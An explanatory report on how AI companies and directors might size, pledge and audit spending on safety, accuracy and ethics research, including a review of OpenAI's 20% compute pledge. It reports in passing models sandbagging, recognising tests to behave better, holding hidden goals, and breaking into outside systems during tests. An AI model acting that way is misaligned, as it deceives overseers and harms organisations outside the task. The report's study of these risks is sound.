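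It isn't yet clear whether any of this changes what companies fund. Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety compute doesn't help much, because no other frontier company has published a comparable figure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both postponed launches for safety reasons, despite having different voting rules. Founder control alone isn't enough, since Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta when it broke up its Responsible AI team. A founder with that control can protect the research from investors or close it down, depending on whether they care about it.

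### Warning signs

The most serious warning sign is a team that can advise but cannot delay a release. Job descriptions are a poor guide to this, so it is better to ask for a record of what the team recommended and what happened next. If a team reviewed 40 releases, asked for a delay six times and never got one, it has no real power, unless all six requests were mistaken. A team that never asked for a delay may have found nothing serious, or may have learned not to ask. It is normal for companies to ignore some advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that companies did not carry out.

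At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to directors, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. That could let one overcautious person block a useful product permanently. A temporary hold is more practical. For example, the head of a research team could delay a release by two weeks, and the chief executive could end the delay early only by giving written reasons to the board. Directors would then know about the disagreements even if the chief executive overruled most of the holds.

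It is also a bad sign if researchers first see a product when it is nearly finished, or if the manager who decides their pay is responsible for launching it on time. Frequent changes of leadership can do as much damage as a budget cut, because a new manager may drop a long study without knowing why the previous manager approved it. Volunteer work shows that employees care, but if the same three people have tested a product for bias in their spare time for two years, the company has decided not to pay for that work.

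Companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues pointed out, so outsiders mostly hear about failures. A company with a good process should be able to describe, at least to its own directors, a release it stopped or changed because of research. It should also be able to name the person who raised the problem, so that a director can check whether that person still works there.

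## Deciding how much would be enough

A director can judge whether a company's research budget is large enough by requiring a fixed share of spending, comparing costs with benefits, planning how the company should divide its compute, or checking whether the research gets results. For a large company, these methods can give answers that differ by more than a billion dollars.

### A fixed share

The best-known demand is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in 2024. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The research to be funded includes work on honesty, bias, the inner workings of models, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse, so it covers a good deal of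 accuracy and ethics research as well as safety research.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training bigger models won't solve these problems, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They also cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. These are good reasons to spend more than companies did in 2023, but they would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. They justify a third only by calling it "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Yet a company that gave a third to safety and ethics and the rest to capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities.

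A target of one third also means little until someone decides what counts as safety research. In the earlier example, the same company devoted 3% of its research compute to safety under the narrow count and 15% under the wide one. To reach a third, it would have to add about 30 percentage points under the narrow count but only about 18 under the wide one.

A more specific proposal appeared in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and AI that outperforms top human experts would score about 210, according to one forecasting model.

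The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd takes the midpoint. To estimate the danger, ptd compares the Chernobyl disaster, which did about $700 billion of damage, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which did $3–6 billion. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, or about seven to eight doublings, so damage on that scale would correspond to 203 to 208 points.

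ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, but a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker still. Most of a plant's safety money buys equipment that engineers already know how to build, so it resembles spending on misuse classifiers more than spending on research. Nor did anyone choose 25% as a target for nuclear plants. Regulators set a standard, and the builder pays whatever it costs to meet it. If AI regulators did the same, the resulting share could be 5% or 60%.

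The proposal makes more sense as a political strategy. ptd says 25% is obviously not enough but thinks companies might accept it, and that it would set a precedent for stricter limits. An easy-to-remember number also has practical advantages. Rivals can adopt the same share, so none loses much ground to the others, and managers can't cut it project by project.

Any fixed share has the weakness of changing with the company's total budget, not with the amount of safety research needed. Anthropic's compute expense quadrupled in a year, so a fixed share would have required its safety teams to find good uses for four times as much compute. If a company halved its research budget after a bad year, a fixed share would let it halve safety research too, even though its models would be as dangerous as before.

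A regulator could instead limit capability research. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. That leaves 29% for everything else, including safety research. But such a limit doesn't guarantee any safety research, because the company could give all the freed compute to customers.

### Costs and benefits

An economist would keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. Suppose the first $1 million of research on a biased hiring tool prevents $5 million of harm to job applicants, the second million prevents $2 million, and the third prevents $800,000. The company should spend $2 million. Spending $3 million would still prevent more harm than it cost, $7.8 million in total, but the third million would cost more than the harm it prevented.

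*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. When US government agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or nearly 6% of gross domestic product (GDP).

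People should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk. If $100,000 per person bought research that removed a tenth of the risk, each person would get a benefit worth $10,000 and lose $90,000 on the deal. Jones's formula for the best share of income to spend, *s*, therefore includes the effect of spending:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, a value of 180 years and an *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

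Jones's full model allows *η* to change as spending rises. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and one year's GDP removes half of that removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes 1 − 0.5^1.58, or two-thirds, of the removable part. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

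| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in 33% it was zero, because even the first dollar averted less than a dollar of harm. In the baseline case, the first dollar averts roughly $3 of harm. If spending were five times less effective, the first dollar would avert only 60 cents of harm, and the best level of spending would be zero.

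The answer therefore depends heavily on how effective research is at lowering the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones tries values from almost useless to almost completely effective. That is an honest approach without data, but it means the 8.1% average mostly reflects which values Jones considered possible.

Companies also can't set their research budgets directly from these percentages. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, around 13 times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. Jones also counts more than research as spending. He draws a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity. By that standard, delaying a powerful model would also count as spending on safety.

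Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis would have governments spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to future generations. Both analyses count harm to everyone. A company that counted only its own losses would spend much less, which may be why Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

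### A planned division of compute

Gan takes a company's compute as given and looks for the best way to change the starting split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In the scenario, AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts over the next 18 months. Danger builds up each month that the company runs a powerful model, and with each increase in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves that danger.

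If a company takes extra safety compute from capability research instead of from customers, its progress slows, and safety knowledge has more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. The company also runs each dangerous model for longer, but on balance a chip taken from capability research reduces danger 25% more than a chip taken from customers.

Taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up when it finishes. If all those chips can then serve customers, customers' share of compute rises from 45% to 95%, so the delay hurts them a lot and it is better to take compute from them now. If none can, their share stays at 45%, and it is better to take compute from capability research. The better choice changes when customers' eventual share is 63.5%.

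It also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that capability research should pay there. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending doesn't serve paying customers, but that share includes safety research and free use of the models, so capability research could easily have less than 64%.

Doing safety research early helps because its discoveries can protect only against danger that is still to come. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, so a discovery made before then helps with most of it. Early research also takes less away from customers, because a given share of compute will serve them better later, when the company has more chips and better models. Gan finds that safety compute should fall relative to customers' compute by at least 10% a month while the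 company can still adjust both. This assumes that safety methods keep working on stronger models. If each new generation made the old methods useless, there would be much less reason to do the research early.

When customers pay for early spending, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario falls from 75% to 51%. This result depends on the scenario's assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes safety research is just powerful enough that a one-year pause would cut the chance to 40%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, with a matching assumption about the pause, the same policy cuts the chance to 14%. In both cases the total danger over the period, −ln(1 − *P*) for a probability of catastrophe *P*, falls by about half. If safety research is less powerful than Gan assumes, the fall would be smaller.

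Gan also doesn't work out how much customers should sacrifice. The regulator in the model lets them lose 11.5% of the value of their AI services over the 18 months. Because that value follows the square root of compute, customers keep (1 − 0.115)² × 45%, or 35.2%, of compute. The rest of their original 45% goes to safety, raising its share from 5% to 14.8%. This nearly triples safety compute but speeds up learning by only about 36%. A regulator who allowed a larger loss would get a larger safety share, so the model is more useful for deciding how best to use a sacrifice than for deciding how large it should be.

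### Results

Customers and the public care less about what a company spends than about whether it fixes known faults and can support its claims that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes one of the most detailed cases for low risk that outsiders can examine. It argues that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that known faults will probably do little harm, and that severe unknown faults are very unlikely. It also lists reasons it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and behave better as a result.

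Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend). They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

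The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the verdict when deciding whether a research budget is enough. If a model is safe because it is weak, the next model may not be safe, and the research done so far won't be enough to show whether it is. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

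Later reviews used more evidence, but their conclusions are hard for readers to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is missing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

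Counting known faults has a different problem, which is that a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, and it found the fourth only after noticing that it had missed some records. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have counted three cases instead of four and appeared to have a better safety record.

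Even good test results may be misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Results are therefore most useful for ordinary harms, such as wrong answers and biased decisions, because researchers can count these harms and see whether they fall, but cannot wait for a catastrophe to happen before judging the research.

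### Whether more money would help

A company may be unable to spend much more on this research without wasting some of it. Good safety researchers are scarce, and a team with ten times the compute but no new ideas will mostly repeat its old experiments on a larger scale. Suppose a company can enlarge its safety team by half each year without lowering its standards, while its total research spending doubles. If safety spending starts at 6% of the total, Anthropic's rough figure for one week in July, and grows only as fast as the team, its share falls to 4.5% in a year. To meet a 25% minimum, the company would then have to hire weaker researchers, buy compute they can't use well, or relabel other work as safety research.

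This is a good reason to increase a budget gradually but a poor reason to keep it where it is. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted. Some may have been weak, but probably not all of them. A company that can't hire enough people itself can pay outside groups like the ones that submitted those proposals.

AI systems could also ease the shortage of researchers. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same week of July, according to EconoTimes. If AI agents can run safety experiments, a company can fund more research without hiring many more people, and compute becomes the main limit. That makes a minimum share of compute more reasonable than it was in 2023.

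But agents speed up capability research too, and perhaps by more, since a program can often check whether new code runs faster or a model scores higher. If agents doubled the pace of capability research but sped up safety research by only a quarter, safety research would have to go another 1.6 times as fast to keep up. That would take about 2.6 times as much compute if its pace follows the square root of compute, as Gan assumes for half of safety learning. It isn't clear how large the real difference is. METR found that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

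A company also can't fully trust safety research done by the kind of model it is meant to test. Anthropic's risk report considers the threat of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Any larger safety budget would therefore have to include money for people and other models to check the research.

Safety research can also speed up capability research, as training on human ratings did. If a company moves ten percentage points of compute from capability to safety, but the safety work advances capabilities a third as much as the work it replaced, capability research effectively loses fewer than seven points. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing to a fixed division of compute even before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. This is a reason to spend extra money first on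 work that does little to advance capabilities, such as tests for dangerous abilities. It is a weaker reason to hold back accuracy research, since customers benefit directly when models make fewer mistakes.

### The view that companies already spend enough

Someone who thinks present spending is enough can point out that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and that zero was the best amount in a third of Jones's simulations. Anthropic also gives up money for safety in ways that don't appear in a research budget. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replying to a critic with a list of costly decisions, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

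Those decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But few of them produce new knowledge, and METR agreed mostly because the models were weak, and companies are spending billions to make them stronger. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic itself has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it hadn't noticed earlier.

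Developers have also been changing their plans quickly. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused some training and that Anthropic saw no need to do so. By late September, Cotra wrote that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. If safety research had kept up with their models, they would presumably have had less reason to slow down.

Probably the deepest disagreement, as Mowshowitz describes it, is over whether careful work with Anthropic's present methods can solve the main problems. If it can, the company mostly needs to do that work better, and a moderately larger budget might be enough. If the problems go well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for every company. Bengio and colleagues also say that some problems may need breakthroughs, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. In that case, even a third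 of the budget might not be enough without a slowdown.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Even people who agree on the total may disagree about how to divide it. Some would rather spend it on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others would rather spend it on preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. Bengio and colleagues write that this is "not a question of either/or", because the two kinds of risk often have similar causes and solutions.

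This is partly true. A method that shows why a model gave an answer can help find both a bias against some job applicants and a hidden goal in the model. But interviews with rejected applicants won't uncover a hidden goal, and testing whether a model can help make a weapon won't help those applicants, so a company with money for only one more project has to choose between them.

Comparing costs and benefits doesn't easily settle whether to fund work on present harms or on preventing catastrophes. Suppose a $1 million study of bias would spare applicants $5 million of harm. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $1 million study of hidden goals would do more good if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by more than one in 680 million. It might easily do that, or it might do nothing, and no experiment could show which.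 People who favour reducing present harms can fairly object that almost any project would look worthwhile under this test, though those who favour preventing catastrophes can fairly reply that ignoring small changes in a huge risk would also be a mistake.

Counting future generations tilts the numbers even further toward preventing catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent argument based on the long-term future implies that we should reduce the risk of catastrophe even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. A company that reasoned this way would stop funding studies of bias.

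The two kinds of research compete less than the argument suggests, because much ethics research needs very little compute. Closing a team of ten people who study effects on users might save $10 million a year, which would add 2.5% to a safety compute budget of $400 million. A company could therefore set the ethics budget by the number of people its products affect and the safety budget by how powerful its models are, and fund both at once.

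### Four answers for one company

A hypothetical company spends $8 billion a year on compute, of which $4 billion goes to capability research, $3.6 billion to serving customers, and $400 million to safety, accuracy and ethics research combined. It also spends $600 million on research staff, including $100 million on staff for those three areas. The total research budget, which excludes compute for serving customers, is $5 billion. Safety, accuracy and ethics research receives $500 million of that, or 10%.

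The share Bengio and colleagues want would be about $1.67 billion, so the company would have to add $1.17 billion. ptd's 25% of compute would be $2 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than now. However, that commitment wouldn't apply yet, because the company's best model scores only 175 on Epoch AI's index.

To compare costs and benefits, the directors look at four proposals:

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Harm averted |
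|---|---|---|
| Test hiring tools for bias | $5 million | $20 million |
| Reduce wrong answers about medicines | $40 million | $90 million |
| Repeat an existing study of privacy | $60 million | $30 million |
| Search new models for hidden goals | $300 million | Unknown |

The tests for bias and the work on medicines are clearly worth funding, and the privacy study isn't. The search for hidden goals is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone in the United States dying by at least one in 11 million. The directors can't check whether it does, so the company should add $345 million if they guess that it does, and $45 million otherwise.

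Gan's division would raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, or about $1.18 billion. The extra $780 million would come from customers' compute if customers are likely to get most of the freed chips later. Otherwise, at least part of it would come from capability research. A regulator who limited customers' losses to less than 11.5% of the value of their services would ask for a smaller share for safety.

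The company's staff found 40 serious faults last year and have fixed 30. Outside testers, working separately, found 20, including 10 that the staff already knew about. If the outsiders' 20 are a fair sample, the staff find about half of all serious faults, so there are probably about 80 in total, including about 30 that nobody has found. The true number could well be higher, because both groups will tend to miss faults that are hard to find. Eight of the ten unfixed faults mainly harm people who aren't customers. The outside reviewers think the company's models are safe mostly because they are weak.

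All four methods suggest that the company should do more, but the amounts run from $45 million to $1.6 billion. The directors could approve the $45 million at once, because it would prevent harm that they can measure. They could start the search for hidden goals on a smaller scale and expand it as fast as the company can hire qualified people. They could also assign someone to fix the eight faults that customers won't complain about. Before the company releases a stronger model, the directors should ask the reviewers whether they would still call it safe if it weren't weak. If the reviewers say no, $345 million is probably too little.

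## Tying a company to a level of funding

Directors can approve a research budget and cut it two months later. If a company wants staff, investors and the public to rely on a level of funding, it has to make a promise that outsiders can check and that would hurt the company if broken. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research is the best-known attempt, but outsiders could not check it, and OpenAI could break it without serious harm to itself.

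### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised that over four years OpenAI would devote to the problem a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date". OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

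The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised compute, according to about six people familiar with its work. It had no chips of its own and depended on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. In December 2023 it still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

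Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

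Leike gave his reasons publicly. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the missing compute.

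Leike's statement supports the anonymous sources' claim of a shortage but doesn't confirm its size, and nobody has published the number of chip-hours the team used. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the company would uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, but he gave no figure for the compute used so far.

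As OpenAI said, its announcement hadn't reserved the compute for a single team. It had reserved it for "superintelligence alignment", and had described work on bias, misuse and the safety of ChatGPT as separate. By 2024 the promise covered safety in general, so OpenAI could count work it had already been doing. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* quotes a post in which Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources", without the words "secured to date". The senators' question had also left those words out. A reader of either could easily have thought that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever use.

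### What the wording allowed

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing power used for a year. A fifth of that is 20 units. If the company's compute then triples three times, to 2,700 units, the same 20 units are only 0.7% of it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold, the equivalent of tripling twice, in the two years to the end of 2025.

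The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. The table shows how many units of compute safety would get under several readings if the total tripled every year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
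|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The first reading, which OpenAI's wording rules out, gives 40 times as much compute as the last two. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team less than one unit in the ten months it existed and still have been on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could still keep the literal promise.

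### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

Each gap in the pledge suggests something that a better one would contain.

| Part | OpenAI's pledge | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Superintelligence alignment, later "safety" | Written rules for what counts, with examples, fixed in advance |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | All research compute used in the same quarter |
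| Dates | Four years, with no amounts along the way | A minimum every quarter |
| Decision-maker | Nobody | A named executive who must supply the minimum |
| Auditor | Nobody | An outside firm that can see the records of individual jobs |
| Consequence | None | A payment or restriction that takes effect automatically |

Pledging a share of a total that grows with the company prevents the dilution in OpenAI's pledge. Even a small constant share then becomes a lot of compute. In Gan's scenario, 5% is twice as much compute after six months as at the start. To protect safety research when the company's total budget shrinks, a company could promise it at least 8% of research compute and promise never to cut the amount by more than a quarter in a year. If research compute fell from 300 units to 150 in a year, safety's allocation would then fall from 24 units to 18 instead of 12.

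The promise should count compute that researchers use, because managers can assign chips to a team and then suspend its jobs. But a team that has to use 8% by the end of March may run pointless experiments in the last week. Letting the team carry unused compute over for a year would help, and so would letting the company meet a shortfall by paying outside researchers.

It also matters who can refuse a team's requests. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team when executives had refused its requests, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI's announcement hadn't made either of them responsible for the 20%. If a promise names the executive who controls the chips, that person can't refuse a request until the team has received its minimum, and a director knows whom to question if the team hasn't received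 it.

Staff are likely to notice a broken promise long before an auditor does, so they need to be free to report it. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. The threat still helps explain why nearly everyone who talked to Kahn about the missing compute spoke anonymously.

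Penalties have to be large enough to matter. If breaking a promise brings a company a gain *G*, and outsiders catch it with probability *p*, a penalty *F* makes breaking it unprofitable only when

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose a company could make an extra $50 million by moving chips from safety research to serving customers, and an auditor would notice 80% of the time. The penalty would have to be more than $62.5 million for the company to lose money on average by moving them.

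A company can impose such a penalty on itself by contract. Enel, an Italian energy company, has sold bonds whose interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point if it misses an emissions target. It missed its 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate. An AI company could sell bonds tied to its research spending, but on $10 billion of bonds, a quarter of a point would add only $25 million a year in interest. To deter the company in the example for a year, the rate would have to rise by more than 0.6 points.

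A company can also make the promise to an official who can go to court. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company about safety and security decisions, such as how to test an unreleased model and what to do if models try to escape. These commitments don't cover budgets, but an attorney general whose approval a company needs could ask for a minimum research budget in the same way.

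### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the report. The group mainly wants to make a slowdown of AI development verifiable, but the same reports could show whether a company had kept a promise about research funding.

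The figures would come from the log of jobs that Dean and Larsen propose, which covers more than research. When serving customers, the company would record the account, the model and the amount of text processed. It would also keep the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids this, and note whether it later trains on the result. Each monitoring job would link to the work it monitors.

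People and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, and another 2% serves customers but produces text that the company trains on. They count both as capability work, for a total of 66%. If they left out the 2%, a company could appear to cut capability research by moving some of its work on training data into customer service.

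Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks. Each report would include the split, the method, the ratios for converting different chips to one unit, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that the compute it can see is split as the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. Hidden compute matters much less if the company promised safety research a fixed amount of compute rather than a share. Suppose a company reports 100 units, 10 of them for safety, but secretly rents another 25 for capability research. Safety's true share is then 8% rather than 10%, but the company would still have kept a promise of 10 units.

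Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would work against a company with strong reasons to cheat. Even with extra auditing, the expected error of about 6% could be larger than a company's whole safety budget. A promise to fund safety research is easier to check, because the auditor can concentrate on the jobs the company labels as safety, which the company has no reason to hide.

For example, a company reports that it used 8% of its compute for safety. An auditor picks 200 of the jobs it counted as safety at random, in proportion to the compute they used, and finds that 20 were capability work. The best estimate of safety's share is then 7.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.9% to 7.5%.

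This works only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled job. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. A company under pressure to meet a minimum would have reason to label an ordinary training run as a study of honesty. Auditors would therefore need to read code and talk to researchers, which few people at a typical accounting firm could do.

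Companies can also object that the log would reveal all their secrets. An auditor who leaked it could give a rival years of research, and customers may not want a stranger reading their conversations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to keep most of this private. Equipment on the network would feed data into a sealed system that outputs only a report in a format agreed in advance. Repeated calculations and physical monitoring would guard against tampering by either side. A government checking a foreign rival might need all this, but for a yearly check on a research budget, a confidentiality agreement and having the auditor work on the company's premises would probably be enough.

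Rivals could learn about a company's plans even from the published totals. If capability research jumped from 50% to 70% of a company's compute in two weeks, its rivals would guess that it had started a large training run. A quarterly average published after a three-month delay would hide the jump and still show whether the company had kept a funding promise.

Executives could still lie, and Dean and Larsen also worry about staff who deceive the executives. But they expect that a chief executive who has to sign the figures will want the company to check them thoroughly first. That seems likely if a false figure has legal consequences, as it does in financial accounts, and less likely if the figures appear only in a blog post.

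### How outside pressure changes the calculation

Some companies won't promise anything unless someone gives them a reason to. The bias tests for hiring tools, for example, cost $5 million a year and spare job applicants $20 million of harm. If the tests also bring the company $2 million a year because a few employers ask for them, the company still loses $3 million a year by running them. Each kind of outside pressure has to make up that difference.

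| Pressure | What changes for the company | When it would run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Customers and reporters can see that it doesn't test | If this would cost it $3 million in lost business |
| Liability | It pays for some of the harm | If it expects to pay at least 15% of the $20 million |
| Required audit | A bad tool fails | If failing would cost it $3 million |
| Levy with a deduction | It owes the money anyway | If it can deduct at least $3 million of the cost |
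| Public procurement | Public bodies buy only tested tools | If their contracts bring at least $3 million of profit |
| Shareholder pressure | Directors may lose votes, or the share price may fall | If enough owners care and have the votes |

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to impose, but it depends on readers who can act on what they learn. A bank can choose a model with fewer errors, but a job applicant can't choose which tool an employer uses. Disclosing which tests are missing therefore helps applicants only if employers, journalists or regulators act on their behalf.

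Liability can apply to harms that customers ignore, provided that the victims can find out and prove what happened. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation from a developer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the developer was careless. That gives companies a stronger reason to study wrong medical answers. The directive does much less for rejected applicants, because it doesn't count discrimination alone as damage.

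A required audit gives a company a reason to fund whatever research it needs to pass, and that reason can be strong. If a new model would earn $100 million a week and failing the audit would delay it by six weeks, the company could justify spending up to $600 million to avoid failing. But the company will study the faults the audit tests for, and may do little about others.

The auditor also has to be independent, which is difficult when the company pays. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of processing, on credits OpenAI paid for, to investigate an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It also describes California's SB 813, which is meant to set up a system for certifying independent verifiers by 2028. Certification can exclude unqualified auditors, but a qualified one may still hesitate to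 upset a client. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

A levy can pay for research without persuading the company that the research is worthwhile. The company in the previous example spends $8 billion a year on compute, so a 1% levy on that spending would raise $80 million a year. If the government gave the money to outside researchers, the company's decision about the bias tests wouldn't change. If the government let the company deduct its own research from the levy, the tests could cost the company nothing, but the company would then want to classify as much of its work as possible as safety or ethics research. Tax officials would have to judge which training runs qualified.

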